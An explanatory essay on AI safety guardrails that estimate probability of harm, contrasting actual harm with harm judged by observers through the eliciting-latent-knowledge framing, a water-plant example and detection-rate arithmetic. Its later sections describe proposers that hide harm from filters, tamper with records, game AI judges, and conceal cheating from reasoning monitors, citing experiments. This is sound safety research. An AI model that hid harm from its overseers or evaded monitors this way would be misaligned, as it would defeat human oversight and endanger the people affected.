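# Actual harm or judged harm: the human-simulator and direct-translator problem in AI harm-probability reports

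## What a harm-probability report is and the two things it can mean

A harm-probability report is the number an AI system gives when asked how likely an action or answer is to cause a specified harm. Developers can build a safety system that refuses when this number is high enough. The number can mean either the probability that the harm happens or the probability that the people who check afterwards conclude that it happened. These probabilities are close for harm that everyone can see, but they differ when the harm leaves the checkers' evidence looking normal. This is a case of a wider problem in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. The wider problem, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is how to train an AI to report what it knows about things its trainers cannot observe.

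Suppose an engineer at a water-treatment plant, or an AI agent that runs part of it, proposes replacing the chemical that clears fine particles from the water. Before anyone makes the change, the managers ask a predictor, an AI system that models the world and forecasts outcomes, how likely the change is to cause serious harm to the people who drink the water. The change may work, or it may fail visibly, with cloudy water and alarms. Or the new chemistry may strip a toxic metal out of old pipes downstream, contaminating the town's drinking water while the plant's sensors, which measure cloudiness, acidity and chlorine, still show normal values.

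Actual harm, or H, is the event that people fall seriously ill because of the change, whether or not anyone notices. Judged harm, or J, is the event that a particular observer with particular evidence (say, the plant's review team with a month of sensor logs) concludes that H occurred. The managers want P(H), the probability of H, but they may get P(J) instead.

### How the number drives a refusal

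The guardrail compares the harm report with a refusal threshold, C, and blocks or allows the action. Suppose the managers have set C at 1 percent. The predictor receives the query (the state of the plant, the proposed change and the harm in question) and returns a probability. The guardrail blocks the change if that probability is 8 percent and allows it if it is 0.2 percent.

The case for checking every action this way is that testing in advance is limited. Yoshua Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that safety tests are spot checks. They can reveal a problem, but passing them is weak evidence that the AI is safe, because deployment may differ from the test and the AI may recognise that it is being tested. A guardrail instead estimates the risk of each action in context, when it is proposed.

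Versions of the idea differ in what they measure. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note that a safety rule has more than one reasonable reading, so their guardrail estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible reading. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a guardrail that computes the log-odds of H, log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, once assuming the system goes ahead and once assuming it abstains. It blocks the action if going ahead raises the log-odds by at least a threshold amount. The paper acknowledges that this comparison assumes abstaining is the safe option. Abstaining might not be safe at a plant that is about to run out of its present chemical.

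All of this depends on the predictor's estimate, and some AI systems would be poor sources for it. An agent trained with rewards for finishing upgrades might have an incentive to give a low estimate. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that imitating human text can pass on human goals, including deceptive ones, and that training on human approval favours answers that please people. They also want a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, which would make a biased estimate hard to detect.

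Their answer is the Scientist AI, a predictor with no goals of its own that explains data and estimates how probable statements are. They intend it partly as a guardrail around other AI systems. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit developing it, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), Bengio describes the goal as a system that reports its beliefs honestly, "including about what might harm us". In this work, "honest" means only calibrated and non-strategic, so an honest predictor can still be wrong.

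The number that Bengio and colleagues want from the Scientist AI is a Bayesian posterior: the probability that follows from a prior (a starting set of probabilities) and the data by Bayes' rule. Each theory T of how the world works gets a weight, which depends on its prior probability and on how well it predicted the data D:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\,P(T)$$

The prior in the 2025 proposal favours short theories, and every extra bit of description halves a theory's starting weight. To forecast harm from an action a, the predictor averages over the theories:

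$$P(H \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(H \mid a, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

Suppose two theories of the plant's pipes end up with equal weight. Under one, the new chemical doesn't affect the pipes, and the probability of harm is 0. Under the other, it causes serious illness with probability 0.4. The posterior probability of harm is then 0.2. A system that settled on a single theory would report either 0 or 0.4, and reporting 0 would be the dangerous mistake. Nobody can compute the full sum over a realistic set of theories, so a neural network has to approximate it.

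However, nothing in this recipe specifies that the predictor must estimate the probability of H. The statement "the review team concludes that people fell ill" has an equally well-defined posterior probability, and a predictor without goals could estimate it just as carefully. Even a predictor with no motive to distort its estimate could therefore report either probability.

### The vault, the camera and the reporter

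Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this second difficulty with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that holds a diamond. The vault has a camera and too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate well, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is a predictor that takes in the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for the actions that score best.

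Some of those actions are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have only the footage to go on. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera produces footage in which the diamond looks safe. Christiano and colleagues see some value in extra cameras but do not want to rely on them, because sufficiently sophisticated plans may defeat any set of sensors. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

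They would rather ask the predictor directly. If it correctly forecasts what a doctored camera will show, its computation must take the doctoring into account somewhere. So they attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and uses it to answer plain questions, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

The "latent" in the problem's name refers to latent variables, facts that someone does not observe directly and has to infer. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a variable is latent for a particular observer. Astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and the planet was latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. ELK concerns facts that are latent for the person asking. The AI may observe the fact, as Galle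 did, or it may have the same evidence as the person and be better at reading it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its laser range measurements to a human operator, who cannot make out any shapes in them. Similarly, the metal in the town's water is latent for the review team, but a predictor that knows the pipes and the chemistry may infer it without measuring it.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. To define the difference precisely, they represent the predictor's and the human's models of the world as two Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which.

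The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the human's. A person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor might store what occupies each point in space. The direct translator finds the diamond among those points and reports the matching place. If the predictor's variables place the diamond in the bag, the answer is "in the bag", whatever the footage shows.

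The *human simulator* works out what a person would infer from only the footage so far, the actions and the predicted footage, and gives that as its answer. The direct translator instead gives what the person should believe. The two agree when people can tell from the footage what happened. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

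The judge can be a person or a piece of software. Friedl and colleagues use the broader term "evaluation simulator" for an AI whose answers match whatever mechanism did the grading. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did this work, sees the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The human simulator can answer without that mapping because it needs only a forecast of the evidence and a good model of the person looking at it.

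### The same two reporters at the water plant

Asked about the new chemical, a direct translator reports P(H). It draws on whatever the predictor holds about pipes, metals and illness. A human simulator reports P(J), and it gets there by another route. It forecasts the sensor logs and then works out what the review team would make of them. Writing e for a possible set of logs:

$$P(J \mid a) = \sum_e P(e \mid a)\,P(\text{team concludes harm} \mid e)$$

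The metal at the tap affects this sum only if it changes a sensor reading, and in the hidden outcome it changes none. The logs look ordinary, so the team concludes that there was no harm. The hidden outcome therefore adds its full probability to P(H) but almost nothing to P(J). If the threshold C lies between P(J) and P(H), the direct translator's report blocks the change and the human simulator's report lets it through. The size of the gap between P(H) and P(J) depends on how often the team misses real harm and how often it sees harm that is not there.

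This problem can arise without anyone intending to deceive. The human simulator's number can be a good forecast of what the review team will say, and the error is reading it as a forecast of illness. Christiano and colleagues keep motives out of the problem. Their questions concern objective facts about the outside world, and the answers do not depend on what the AI is "trying" to do. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) makes the same point with a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. People rate the footage highly because it looks good, and training strengthens whatever produced it, so the thief is not outwitting the AI. At the plant, nobody tampers with the sensors, but the pipes corrode while the sensors measure other things.

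A predictor therefore does not escape the problem by lacking goals. Friedl and colleagues write about agents but state that their results apply equally to non-agentic systems, and they name the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues accept in the 2026 paper that their design only partly mitigates the ELK problem. They note that a question about what people say would reveal only what a human would say, and much of their design goes into keeping statements about what people say separate from statements about the world.

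### Ignorance and omission

A harm report can also be too low simply because the predictor hasn't learned that the new chemical attacks old pipes. A direct translator would reproduce that error. Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers, which match the world, from honest ones, which match the answerer's own best guess. An honest answer can therefore be false. Better data or a better model can fix gaps in what the predictor has learned. ELK concerns the case where the predictor has the relevant knowledge but the report omits it.

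Christiano and colleagues count an answer as this kind of failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong. It is hard to say what "knows" means for a neural network, and Friedl and colleagues note that philosophers have no agreed theory of knowledge to apply. Christiano and colleagues offer a practical sign instead, which is that the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while its answer denies the event. At the plant, a predictor would show this sign if it forecast that a laboratory test would find metal in the tap water and that hospital admissions would rise over the following year, but still put the probability of serious harm at 0.2 percent.

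The vault example makes such knowledge look easier to establish than it is. Tampering changes what the camera shows, so a predictor can hardly forecast the footage well without representing the tampering in some way. At the plant, the metal doesn't affect anything the sensors measure. A predictor trained only on sensor logs could forecast them perfectly without containing any information about the metal, and then even a faithful reporter could not extract a warning. The human-simulator and direct-translator problem arises at the plant for a predictor that has also learned about, say, pipe chemistry or the medical records of other towns.

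Experiments on current language models give some reason to expect this kind of knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could often estimate whether their own answers were correct, and in which researchers recovered truth-related information from a model's internal activity without labelling any of it as true or false. The paper concludes that models often have relevant knowledge before their outputs reliably express it. Those experiments were not about concealed harm, so they support the general premise but provide little evidence about any particular plant.

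When the predictor has the information needed to estimate P(H) but the reporter is a human simulator, improving the predictor makes the report a better estimate of P(J) without bringing it closer to P(H). This is because a better predictor forecasts the sensor logs and models the review team more accurately.

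## When actual harm and judged harm come apart, and by how much

The size of the gap depends on two rates. The detection rate, s, is the probability that the observer judges a harmful outcome to be harmful. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that the observer judges a harmless outcome to be harmful. At the water plant, s is the chance that the review team would notice illness caused by the new chemical, and f is the chance that the team would report illness when the chemical caused none.

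Write h for P(H). The team can arrive at a verdict of harm in two ways. Either harm occurs and the team notices it, which has probability s·h, or no harm occurs and the team thinks it did, which has probability f·(1 − h). Adding the two gives the probability of judged harm:

$$P(J) = s\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

Every term in the equation is conditional on the proposed action. Epidemiologists use the same equation to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it with h as the share of people who have a disease, s as the test's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) and 1 − f as its specificity (the share of people without the disease who test negative).

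Suppose the predictor's knowledge of pipes and chemistry puts h at 0.30, while s is 0.05 and f is 0.01. Then

$$P(J) = 0.05 \times 0.30 + 0.01 \times 0.70 = 0.022$$

The refusal threshold C is 0.05, so the guardrail blocks the change if the direct translator reports 0.30 but allows it if the human simulator reports 0.022.

Even a careful team can have a detection rate of 5 percent. The 0.30 might consist of a 0.015 chance of a visible failure, which the team always catches, and a 0.285 chance of metal poisoning, which it never catches. Then s = 0.015/0.30 = 0.05.

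With these error rates, the human simulator's report can only range from 1 percent, when harm is impossible, to 5 percent, when harm is certain. When an action's true risk is 1 percent, the report is 1.04 percent, which is almost exactly right, but when the true risk is 30 percent, the report is 2.2 percent. So if the managers compared the reports with the true rate of harm on routine, low-risk changes, they would find nothing wrong.

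### How much harm gets past the threshold

The formula is simplest when there are no false alarms. With f = 0, the human simulator reports s·h, and the guardrail refuses only if s·h is at least C. It therefore passes every action with h below C/s. For C = 0.05:

| Detection rate s | Actions that pass on the human simulator's report |
|---|---|
| 1 | h below 0.05 |
| 0.5 | h below 0.10 |
| 0.2 | h below 0.25 |
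| 0.1 | h below 0.50 |
| 0.05 | everything short of certain harm |
| less than 0.05 | everything |

If s is below C, the guardrail refuses nothing, because the report is only s even when harm is certain. False alarms change the cut-off to (C − f)/(s − f), provided f is smaller than both s and C. For s = 0.1 and f = 0.01, the cut-off drops from 0.50 to about 0.44.

It is tempting to keep the human simulator and correct its number. Solving the formula for h gives

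$$h = \frac{P(J) - f}{s - f}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Edwards and colleagues apply it to an East African health study in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had compared the test with a laboratory assay and estimated its sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4 percent, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. The correction fails if s equals f, because a positive verdict is then equally likely with or without the disease.

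The rapid test is a far better detector than the review team. In the plant example, s − f is only 0.04, so an error of 0.01 in the report would move the corrected estimate of h by 0.25.

The correction also needs values of s and f that hold for the action in question. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar correction to an AI judge that looks at a final screenshot and decides whether another AI has finished its task. The judge's error rates differed between macOS, Windows and Linux, which are much more alike than two novel plans for a water system. Estimating s for harm also requires a sample of harmful outcomes confirmed by better means. Undiscovered harms can't enter that sample, so an estimate of s from known harms will tend to be too high.

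### Why an observer misses harm

The detection rate can be low because the record doesn't match the world. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a weather station whose wind gauge jams and reports "no wind" in all weathers. Anyone who relies on that station misses the wind unless they also have readings from another. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a similar failure in software, a one-line miscalculation in TRL, a Hugging Face library for training language models. The training loss fell and the evaluation metrics appeared to improve, although the computation was wrong throughout the affected runs. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with DeepSeek-V3's specification. A person can also falsify a record, with the same effect on s. In all these cases, an independent record exposes the problem unless it is wrong in the same way.

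Other harm is too slight for the observer's instruments to detect. A kitchen scale that reads to the nearest gram doesn't register a few threads of saffron, but a laboratory balance does. Similarly, the observer's instruments can't detect the metal at the plant, but a laboratory test of the tap water would raise s at once.

Delay also lowers s, because harm may appear only after the review ends. The plant's review team has one month of logs, but the illness might take a year to show up in hospital admissions, long after the team has given its verdict. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a related case, a mental-health chatbot that makes users more vulnerable over many conversations even though each reply looks safe. A reviewer who reads replies one at a time would have a detection rate near zero, while one who followed the same users for a year might have a higher rate.

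Sometimes the observer has all the evidence but lacks the expertise to interpret it. Friedl and colleagues imagine an engineer who labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, some of which contain faults too subtle for the engineer to spot. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured something similar with a small language model that wrote programs and then judged them. The model accepted about 45 percent of the programs that failed hidden tests. Human judges make errors too, but researchers seldom report how reliable their judgments are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers on training AI from human feedback, most of which did not report how often their raters agreed. Even high agreement would not show that the judgments were correct, since raters with the same training can miss the same things.

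In all of these cases, a particular observer cannot detect the harm, but someone with a second record, a better instrument, more time or more knowledge could.

Harm spread thinly over many people is harder to classify. If a rounding error overcharges a million customers by one cent each, no customer is likely to complain, but an auditor who adds up the accounts will find the missing $10,000. Illness can be harder to detect. Suppose a town normally has 1,000 cases a year of a common disease, the new chemical causes 10 more, and the disease leaves no trace of its cause that would distinguish those 10 patients from the rest. Chance alone moves the yearly count by about 32 in either direction, so even an observer with perfect medical records could not see the increase in one year. A century of records might reveal it if the background rate stayed constant. If the rate changed, the harm could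 be undetectable in principle from all the records the town will ever produce.

Finally, some harm stops people from reporting it. A telephone company that counts faults by calls to its helpline will record few on the day the whole network fails. An engineer outside the network can still see the failure, so this too is a limit on one observer. In the extreme case, a harm leaves no observer anywhere, so nobody concludes that it happened, and s is zero however good the sensors were. Nobody could detect that harm after the event, even in principle, but a predictor could still forecast it, and a direct translator could report a high P(H) while P(J) was zero.

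Less extreme cases also matter. Bengio and colleagues' examples of events that H might name include an AI system reducing people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, for instance by persuading operators to disable monitoring. People are then less likely to detect whatever the system does next.

The remedy for a low s therefore depends on its cause. Money and patience can improve the observer's instruments, records and expertise. They help less when the harm is a small increase in a common disease, and not at all when nobody survives the harm.

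### Harmless outcomes that look alarming

The human simulator can also overestimate harm. Engineers sometimes trace leaks with a harmless dye, which can turn tap water green. Worried residents call their doctors, and a review team that counts the calls may conclude that people are falling ill. If the true risk from the dye is 0.001, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.08, the human simulator reports about 0.081, and a guardrail with C at 0.05 blocks a procedure that is almost certainly safe.

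If s is at least f, the report never falls below f. This limits how far the managers can compensate for missed harm by lowering the threshold. In the earlier example f was 0.01, so if they went back to a threshold of 1 percent, the guardrail would block the dangerous chemical, but also every other proposal with the same error rates, including those that could not hurt anyone.

When real harm is rare, most alarms are false. If one output in 10,000 is a real failure and f is 1 percent, reviewers face about 100 false alarms for every real one. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports this problem at MagicSchool, an educational AI service that checks its products with 21 automated evaluators. Its developers made the evaluators less likely to raise an alarm, and used a pool of severe failures to check that they still caught the worst cases. They also let panels of AI judges stop at the first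 passing verdict, so a panel flags an output only if every judge does. This cuts false alarms but also lowers the detection rate. If two independent judges each have s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the panel has s = 0.81 and f = 0.01.

An AI that learns from people's verdicts may also spend effort on avoiding false alarms. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study training on feedback from humans who see only part of what happened. They assume that each state of the world always produces the same observation. They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly the best, it leads people to overestimate how well it does, sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, or both. An AI trained this way to run a water plant might add an expensive treatment that makes the water sparkle but doesn't make it safer.

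### What a filter leaves behind

So far the formula has described single actions, but a guardrail checks many and passes only some of them. Suppose it checks 1,000 proposals, of which 900 are harmless, 50 are openly harmful, and 50 are harmful in a way the observer cannot see. A perfect filter on actual harm would remove all 100 harmful proposals and pass the 900 harmless ones. A filter on judged harm can remove the 50 openly harmful proposals, but it passes the other 950, including the 50 whose harm is hidden.

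The filter has reduced the share of harmful proposals from 10 percent to 5.3 percent. The same figure follows from the negative predictive value, which is the probability that a case is truly negative given a negative test. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula. With s = 0.5, f = 0 and a harm rate of 0.1, the value is 0.9/0.95, or 94.7 percent, which leaves 5.3 percent harmful.

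However, concealed harm made up half of the harm before filtering and makes up all of it afterwards. The observer will see no harm among the 950 and might take this as proof that the filter works. The Rogan-Gladen correction does not fix this. An auditor who measured s on the original 1,000 proposals would get 0.5, and dividing an observed harm rate of zero by 0.5 still gives zero. That estimate of s no longer applies, because the detection rate among the proposals that passed is zero.

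This example assumes that the filter doesn't affect the proposals. Suppose instead that the proposer revises each of the 50 refused proposals until it passes. Some revisions will remove the harm, but others may remove only the signs of it. If all 50 remove only the signs, all 1,000 proposals pass and 100 of them are harmful, as many as with no filter.

### Why an optimising proposer makes the gap wider

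A proposer optimises against the filter when it searches for plans that pass, or learns from which plans passed before. If a harmful plan needs fewer resources or less time than the safe ones, and the filter rejects only harm that the observer would see, then a version of that plan with its harm out of view scores best. Christiano and colleagues argue that if training produces a human simulator in their SmartVault example, the search for good plans again rewards tampering with the sensors whenever that would fool people.

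Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, mainly derive bounds on the probability of harm and test them in a small simulation, but they also offer a simple model of how an agent can corrupt the record of harm. After each action the world enters a new state, which they split into two parts:

$$\text{next state} = (\text{harm part},\ \text{rest})$$

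The harm part of the state specifies whether harm occurred. The rest covers everything else, which at the plant includes the sensors, the database and the staff who read it. A rule assigns each whole state a record of either harm or no harm. The record matches the harm part under all but a few conditions of the rest, and those few are difficult to reach. An agent that brings about one of them can get actual harm recorded as no harm.

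If the corrupted record always shows "no harm" and the record is otherwise accurate, the detection rate for an action a is

$$s(a) = 1 - P(\text{the rest corrupts the record} \mid H, a)$$

So s depends on the action, which lets the proposer influence it. Ordinary actions almost never reach the corrupting conditions, so an audit of them would find s close to 1. A strong search may reach those conditions because harmful plans pass under them. An audit of ordinary actions therefore reveals less about the plans a proposer will submit as the proposer gets better at searching. A direct translator would remove the advantage of reaching those conditions if the predictor represents the harm, because corrupting the record would not lower the harm probability the translator reports.

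The detection rate has fallen in this way in experiments with AI judges. Zhou had a language model answer grade-school arithmetic problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on the answers it accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy, which was checked against the correct solutions but not used in training, stayed near 20 percent. If a wrong answer counts as a harm, the detection rate is the share of wrong answers the judge rejected, and it fell from about 35 percent to 9 percent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed.

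In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a small model trained on a larger model's approval also showed no measurable gain in accuracy on its usual answers, but it gained about 5 percentage points when the reward was based on the correct solutions instead. One answer the larger model accepted was fluently written but gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

Zhou's gap was so wide partly because the model gave so many wrong answers. The experiment suppressed step-by-step reasoning to keep accuracy low. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was between 76 and 88 percent and the gap shrank to between 9 and 13 percentage points. The formula predicts this limit, since h − P(J) can never be larger than h. If nearly all of a proposer's plans are safe, actual harm can exceed judged harm by only a little on average.

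Stronger judges and panels did not solve the problem. A panel of three models from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still passed 55 percent of the wrong answers. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72 percent to about 1 percent. But this judge could work out the answers itself. An observer of concealed harm would need a comparable way to find out what happened without relying on evidence the proposer can affect.

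Zhou found the same pattern in programming and competition mathematics without training the proposer, by generating several answers and keeping the one the judge rated highest. A guardrail that lets an agent submit plans until one passes has a similar selection effect.

Google saw a detection rate fall after applying training pressure to visible signs of misbehaviour. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the training signal acted on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in that reasoning, while features associated with cheating rose by 26 percent in the solutions. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. For an observer who reads only the reasoning, the highest possible detection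 rate s would therefore have dropped from about 89 to 64 percent. In a comparable run where the training signal was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

A corrupted record can also mislead the predictor. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories it might hold about what an entry in its harm data means, either that harm occurred or that harm was recorded. While the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of data changes their relative weight. If the recording fails, the theory about records fits the data better. Suppose the theories start with equal weight and a harm goes unrecorded. If the theory of actual harm gave the entry "no harm" a probability of 0.1 and the theory of recorded harm gave it 0.9, the odds are now nine to one for recorded harm. The predictor has updated correctly and moved towards reporting P(J).

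The suggested defence is to act before the first failure, while a sufficiently cautious guardrail is very probably still using both theories. The guardrail could then block the first attempt to tamper with the record, but only if the theory of actual harm counts the tampering itself as a harm, as well as the injury it would hide.

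## Wording the harm event the predictor is asked about

Even a perfect direct translator answers only the question that someone puts to it. If the managers at the water plant word that question badly, they can get P(J) from a reporter that is working as intended. They could ask about the new chemical in at least five ways:

| Kind of event | Question about the new chemical |
|---|---|
| Sensor or record reading | Will any plant sensor leave its permitted range in the month after the change? |
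| Verdict of a named observer | Will the review team conclude, when it meets after one month, that the change made people seriously ill? |
| Verdict of an idealised observer | Would a panel of toxicologists conclude this if it had ten years and could order any test? |
| Physical or medical outcome | Will the change give at least ten residents kidney failure within two years? |
| Plain language | Will the change cause serious harm? |

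### Readings and verdicts

The predictor only has to forecast cloudiness, acidity and chlorine to answer the sensor question. The managers can check every forecast within a month and nobody can dispute the result, so this is the easiest wording to train on and score. But the metal changes none of these readings, so the question misses the poisoning. The managers could choose a better record, such as the metal content of water from fifty kitchen taps. The predictor would then need to know how the chemical acts on old pipes. This question would catch the poisoning if someone had thought to test for the right metal, but an agent could still pass by flushing the taps before the test.

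The question about the review team is a request for P(J). With the figures used earlier, a human simulator and a direct translator both answer 0.022, because the predictor assigns a low probability to the team finding harm. Solving ELK would not help, since the answer is already true. Answering requires knowledge of what the logs will contain and how the team reads them, but no more knowledge of toxicology than the team has. The probability excludes any harm the team fails to detect.

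### An observer with more evidence and time

The toxicologists would do much better. Suppose they would catch nine in ten of the metal poisonings and raise no false alarms. The total risk of 0.30 consisted of 0.015 for a visible failure and 0.285 for the metal, so the answer is now

$$0.015 + 0.9 \times 0.285 \approx 0.27$$

This probability is far above the threshold of 0.05, so the guardrail blocks the change. To estimate it, the predictor has to know the chemistry, which tests the panel would order and how the panel would interpret the results. But nobody ever convenes the panel, so the managers have no verdict to score the answer against.

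The panel still fails when a harm leaves no evidence. If the only trace of the poisoning is ten extra cases among 1,000 ordinary ones, ten years of tests may not reveal it. The managers could avoid this by stipulating that the panel knows all the facts, including whether the chemical made anyone ill. The panel's verdict would then always match H, but only because its definition would include H, so asking about the verdict would have no advantage over asking about H directly.

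An observer can also have the evidence but lack the concepts to understand it. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack on the vault that corrupts a computer's memory through a property of transistors that people haven't discovered. The actions look innocent to an observer who doesn't know the physics. AI assistants could help people learn more, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that people could always learn enough this way at a reasonable cost. A future system that predicts how proteins fold, for instance, might be much cheaper to train than one that can also explain the folding. So even the best-informed observer that anyone could afford to create might know less than the predictor.

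### Medical outcomes and plain language

The kidney question does not mention observers. Answering it requires knowledge of what the chemical does to the pipes, how much metal people would drink and what that dose does to their kidneys.

This question misses any harm its author left out. The metal might damage children's brains but spare everyone's kidneys, cause only nine cases, or take three years to cause harm. An agent that searches for plans that pass can end up choosing one whose harm the question doesn't cover, just as it can choose one whose harm the sensors don't detect.

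The question also needs to separate harm the change causes from harm that would happen anyway. A town with fifty new cases of kidney failure every year will almost certainly have at least ten next year, whatever the plant does. If the managers asked only whether ten residents would develop kidney failure, the answer would be close to 1 for every proposal. They can instead ask about cases that the change causes, or compare the probability of harm if they go ahead with the probability if they abstain, as the guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper does.

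That paper's examples include severe mental-health harm to N initially healthy users, and a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in one actor beyond a threshold. The designers have to set N and the threshold. The safety argument works better for some events than for others. It concerns harms that require the predictor to make many coordinated underestimates, or very large ones, and it excludes mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. The argument therefore offers no protection if the predictor underestimates the kidney risk because nobody has studied the metal.

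Plain language avoids the need to list every illness. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues considered it impractical to label enough examples of harm by hand. They suggested that a system could learn to interpret ordinary sentences as formal events, and represent any ambiguity as a probability distribution over interpretations. The report is then an average:

$$P(\text{serious harm}) = \sum_i P(\text{reading } i)\;P(\text{harm under reading } i)$$

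For each reading of "harm", the predictor must meet the same requirements as for the medical question, and it must also have learned how people use the word. The 2026 paper also requires semantic coverage, which means the predictor must not confidently rule out the intended reading unless the data logically exclude it. The predictor can still miss a harm if no reading covers it, or if only readings with little weight do.

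One of those readings may be J. People usually call something harmful after they have noticed the harm, so past uses of the word fit "harm" and "noticed harm" almost equally well. If the predictor favours "noticed harm" by nine to one, as it did in the earlier example after one unrecorded harm, its report is

$$0.1 \times 0.30 + 0.9 \times 0.022 = 0.0498$$

This is just below the threshold, so the guardrail allows the chemical. A guardrail that refuses whenever any plausible reading exceeds the threshold would still block it, if a reading with a one-in-ten chance counts as plausible.

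For the plant, the medical wording is the best of the five against concealed harm, because whether it misses a harm doesn't depend on what anyone can see. The managers could also ask the plain-language question to catch illnesses they forgot to list, and refuse if either probability is too high.

### Harms that depend on what people think

So far H has been a fact about bodies, and nobody's opinion could change it. Some harms are different. Suppose the plant wants to add a medicine to the water that would improve most residents' health. Many people would say that this wrongs residents who haven't agreed to it, even if they benefit. The event is then

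$$H = \text{the plant adds the medicine, and some residents have not agreed}$$

H now includes the residents' judgement. The review team's verdict about what the residents agreed to is separate and can be wrong. If the plant forges the consent forms, H occurs and the team notices nothing wrong. The predictor's answer therefore has to depend on what the residents actually agreed to, which is a latent fact like the metal in the pipes.

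In other cases the observer's verdict causes harm. If the team wrongly announces that the water is poisonous, residents may suffer months of anxiety. That anxiety is a real harm but a different one from poisoning, so the managers should ask about the two separately.

The managers also have to specify when the residents must agree and what they must know. If approval after the event counts, an AI could add the medicine first and persuade people later. Christiano and colleagues face a similar problem in deciding how people should evaluate possible futures. They separate the person who judges a future from the people who live in it, so that making the inhabitants easy to please doesn't improve the score. At the plant, the managers could ask whether the residents as they are today would agree if they knew the predictor's forecast.

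This brings back an idealised observer, but with better reason, because a resident's informed agreement is part of what makes the medicine acceptable, while a panel's opinion doesn't affect whether the metal damages someone's kidneys. Still, Christiano and colleagues note that the person judging may have different preferences from everyone living in the future being judged.

Whether the plant *wrongs* the residents is a moral question, and people may disagree about it even when they agree on all the facts. Bengio and colleagues would have the Scientist AI's training data record contested moral claims only as things people said. The data could state that a certain person said "torture is wrong", which is true or false on any view of morality, but not that torture is wrong. The 2026 paper doesn't claim that the predictor will converge on moral truth, and its accuracy argument covers only claims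 with a definite truth value. That includes "Some residents have not agreed to the medicine", if the managers define agreement carefully, but may not include "The plant wrongs the residents".

The paper also leaves the choice of H to people, because it is a normative decision. Its theorems apply to whatever event the designers pick, so they cannot show that the choice was good. Bengio and colleagues think a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. But they say H need not be perfect, because in their design it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. A flawed H is probably less dangerous in a guardrail than as an AI's goal, but a capable agent can still search for harmful plans that H does not cover.

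### From plain facts to questions of value

Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions whose answers would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was happening. They call this *narrow* elicitation. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, the reporter doesn't have to determine whether the result is really a strawberry, but it mustn't report that the result grew on a plant.

They mainly want to know why people look safe on camera. The people may be safe, or someone may have replaced them with actors or pointed the camera at a moving picture. The reporter doesn't have to explain an unfamiliar technology, as long as it doesn't give the ordinary explanation when that explanation is false. Likewise, it doesn't have to explain pipe corrosion to the managers if it reports that the water isn't safe to drink.

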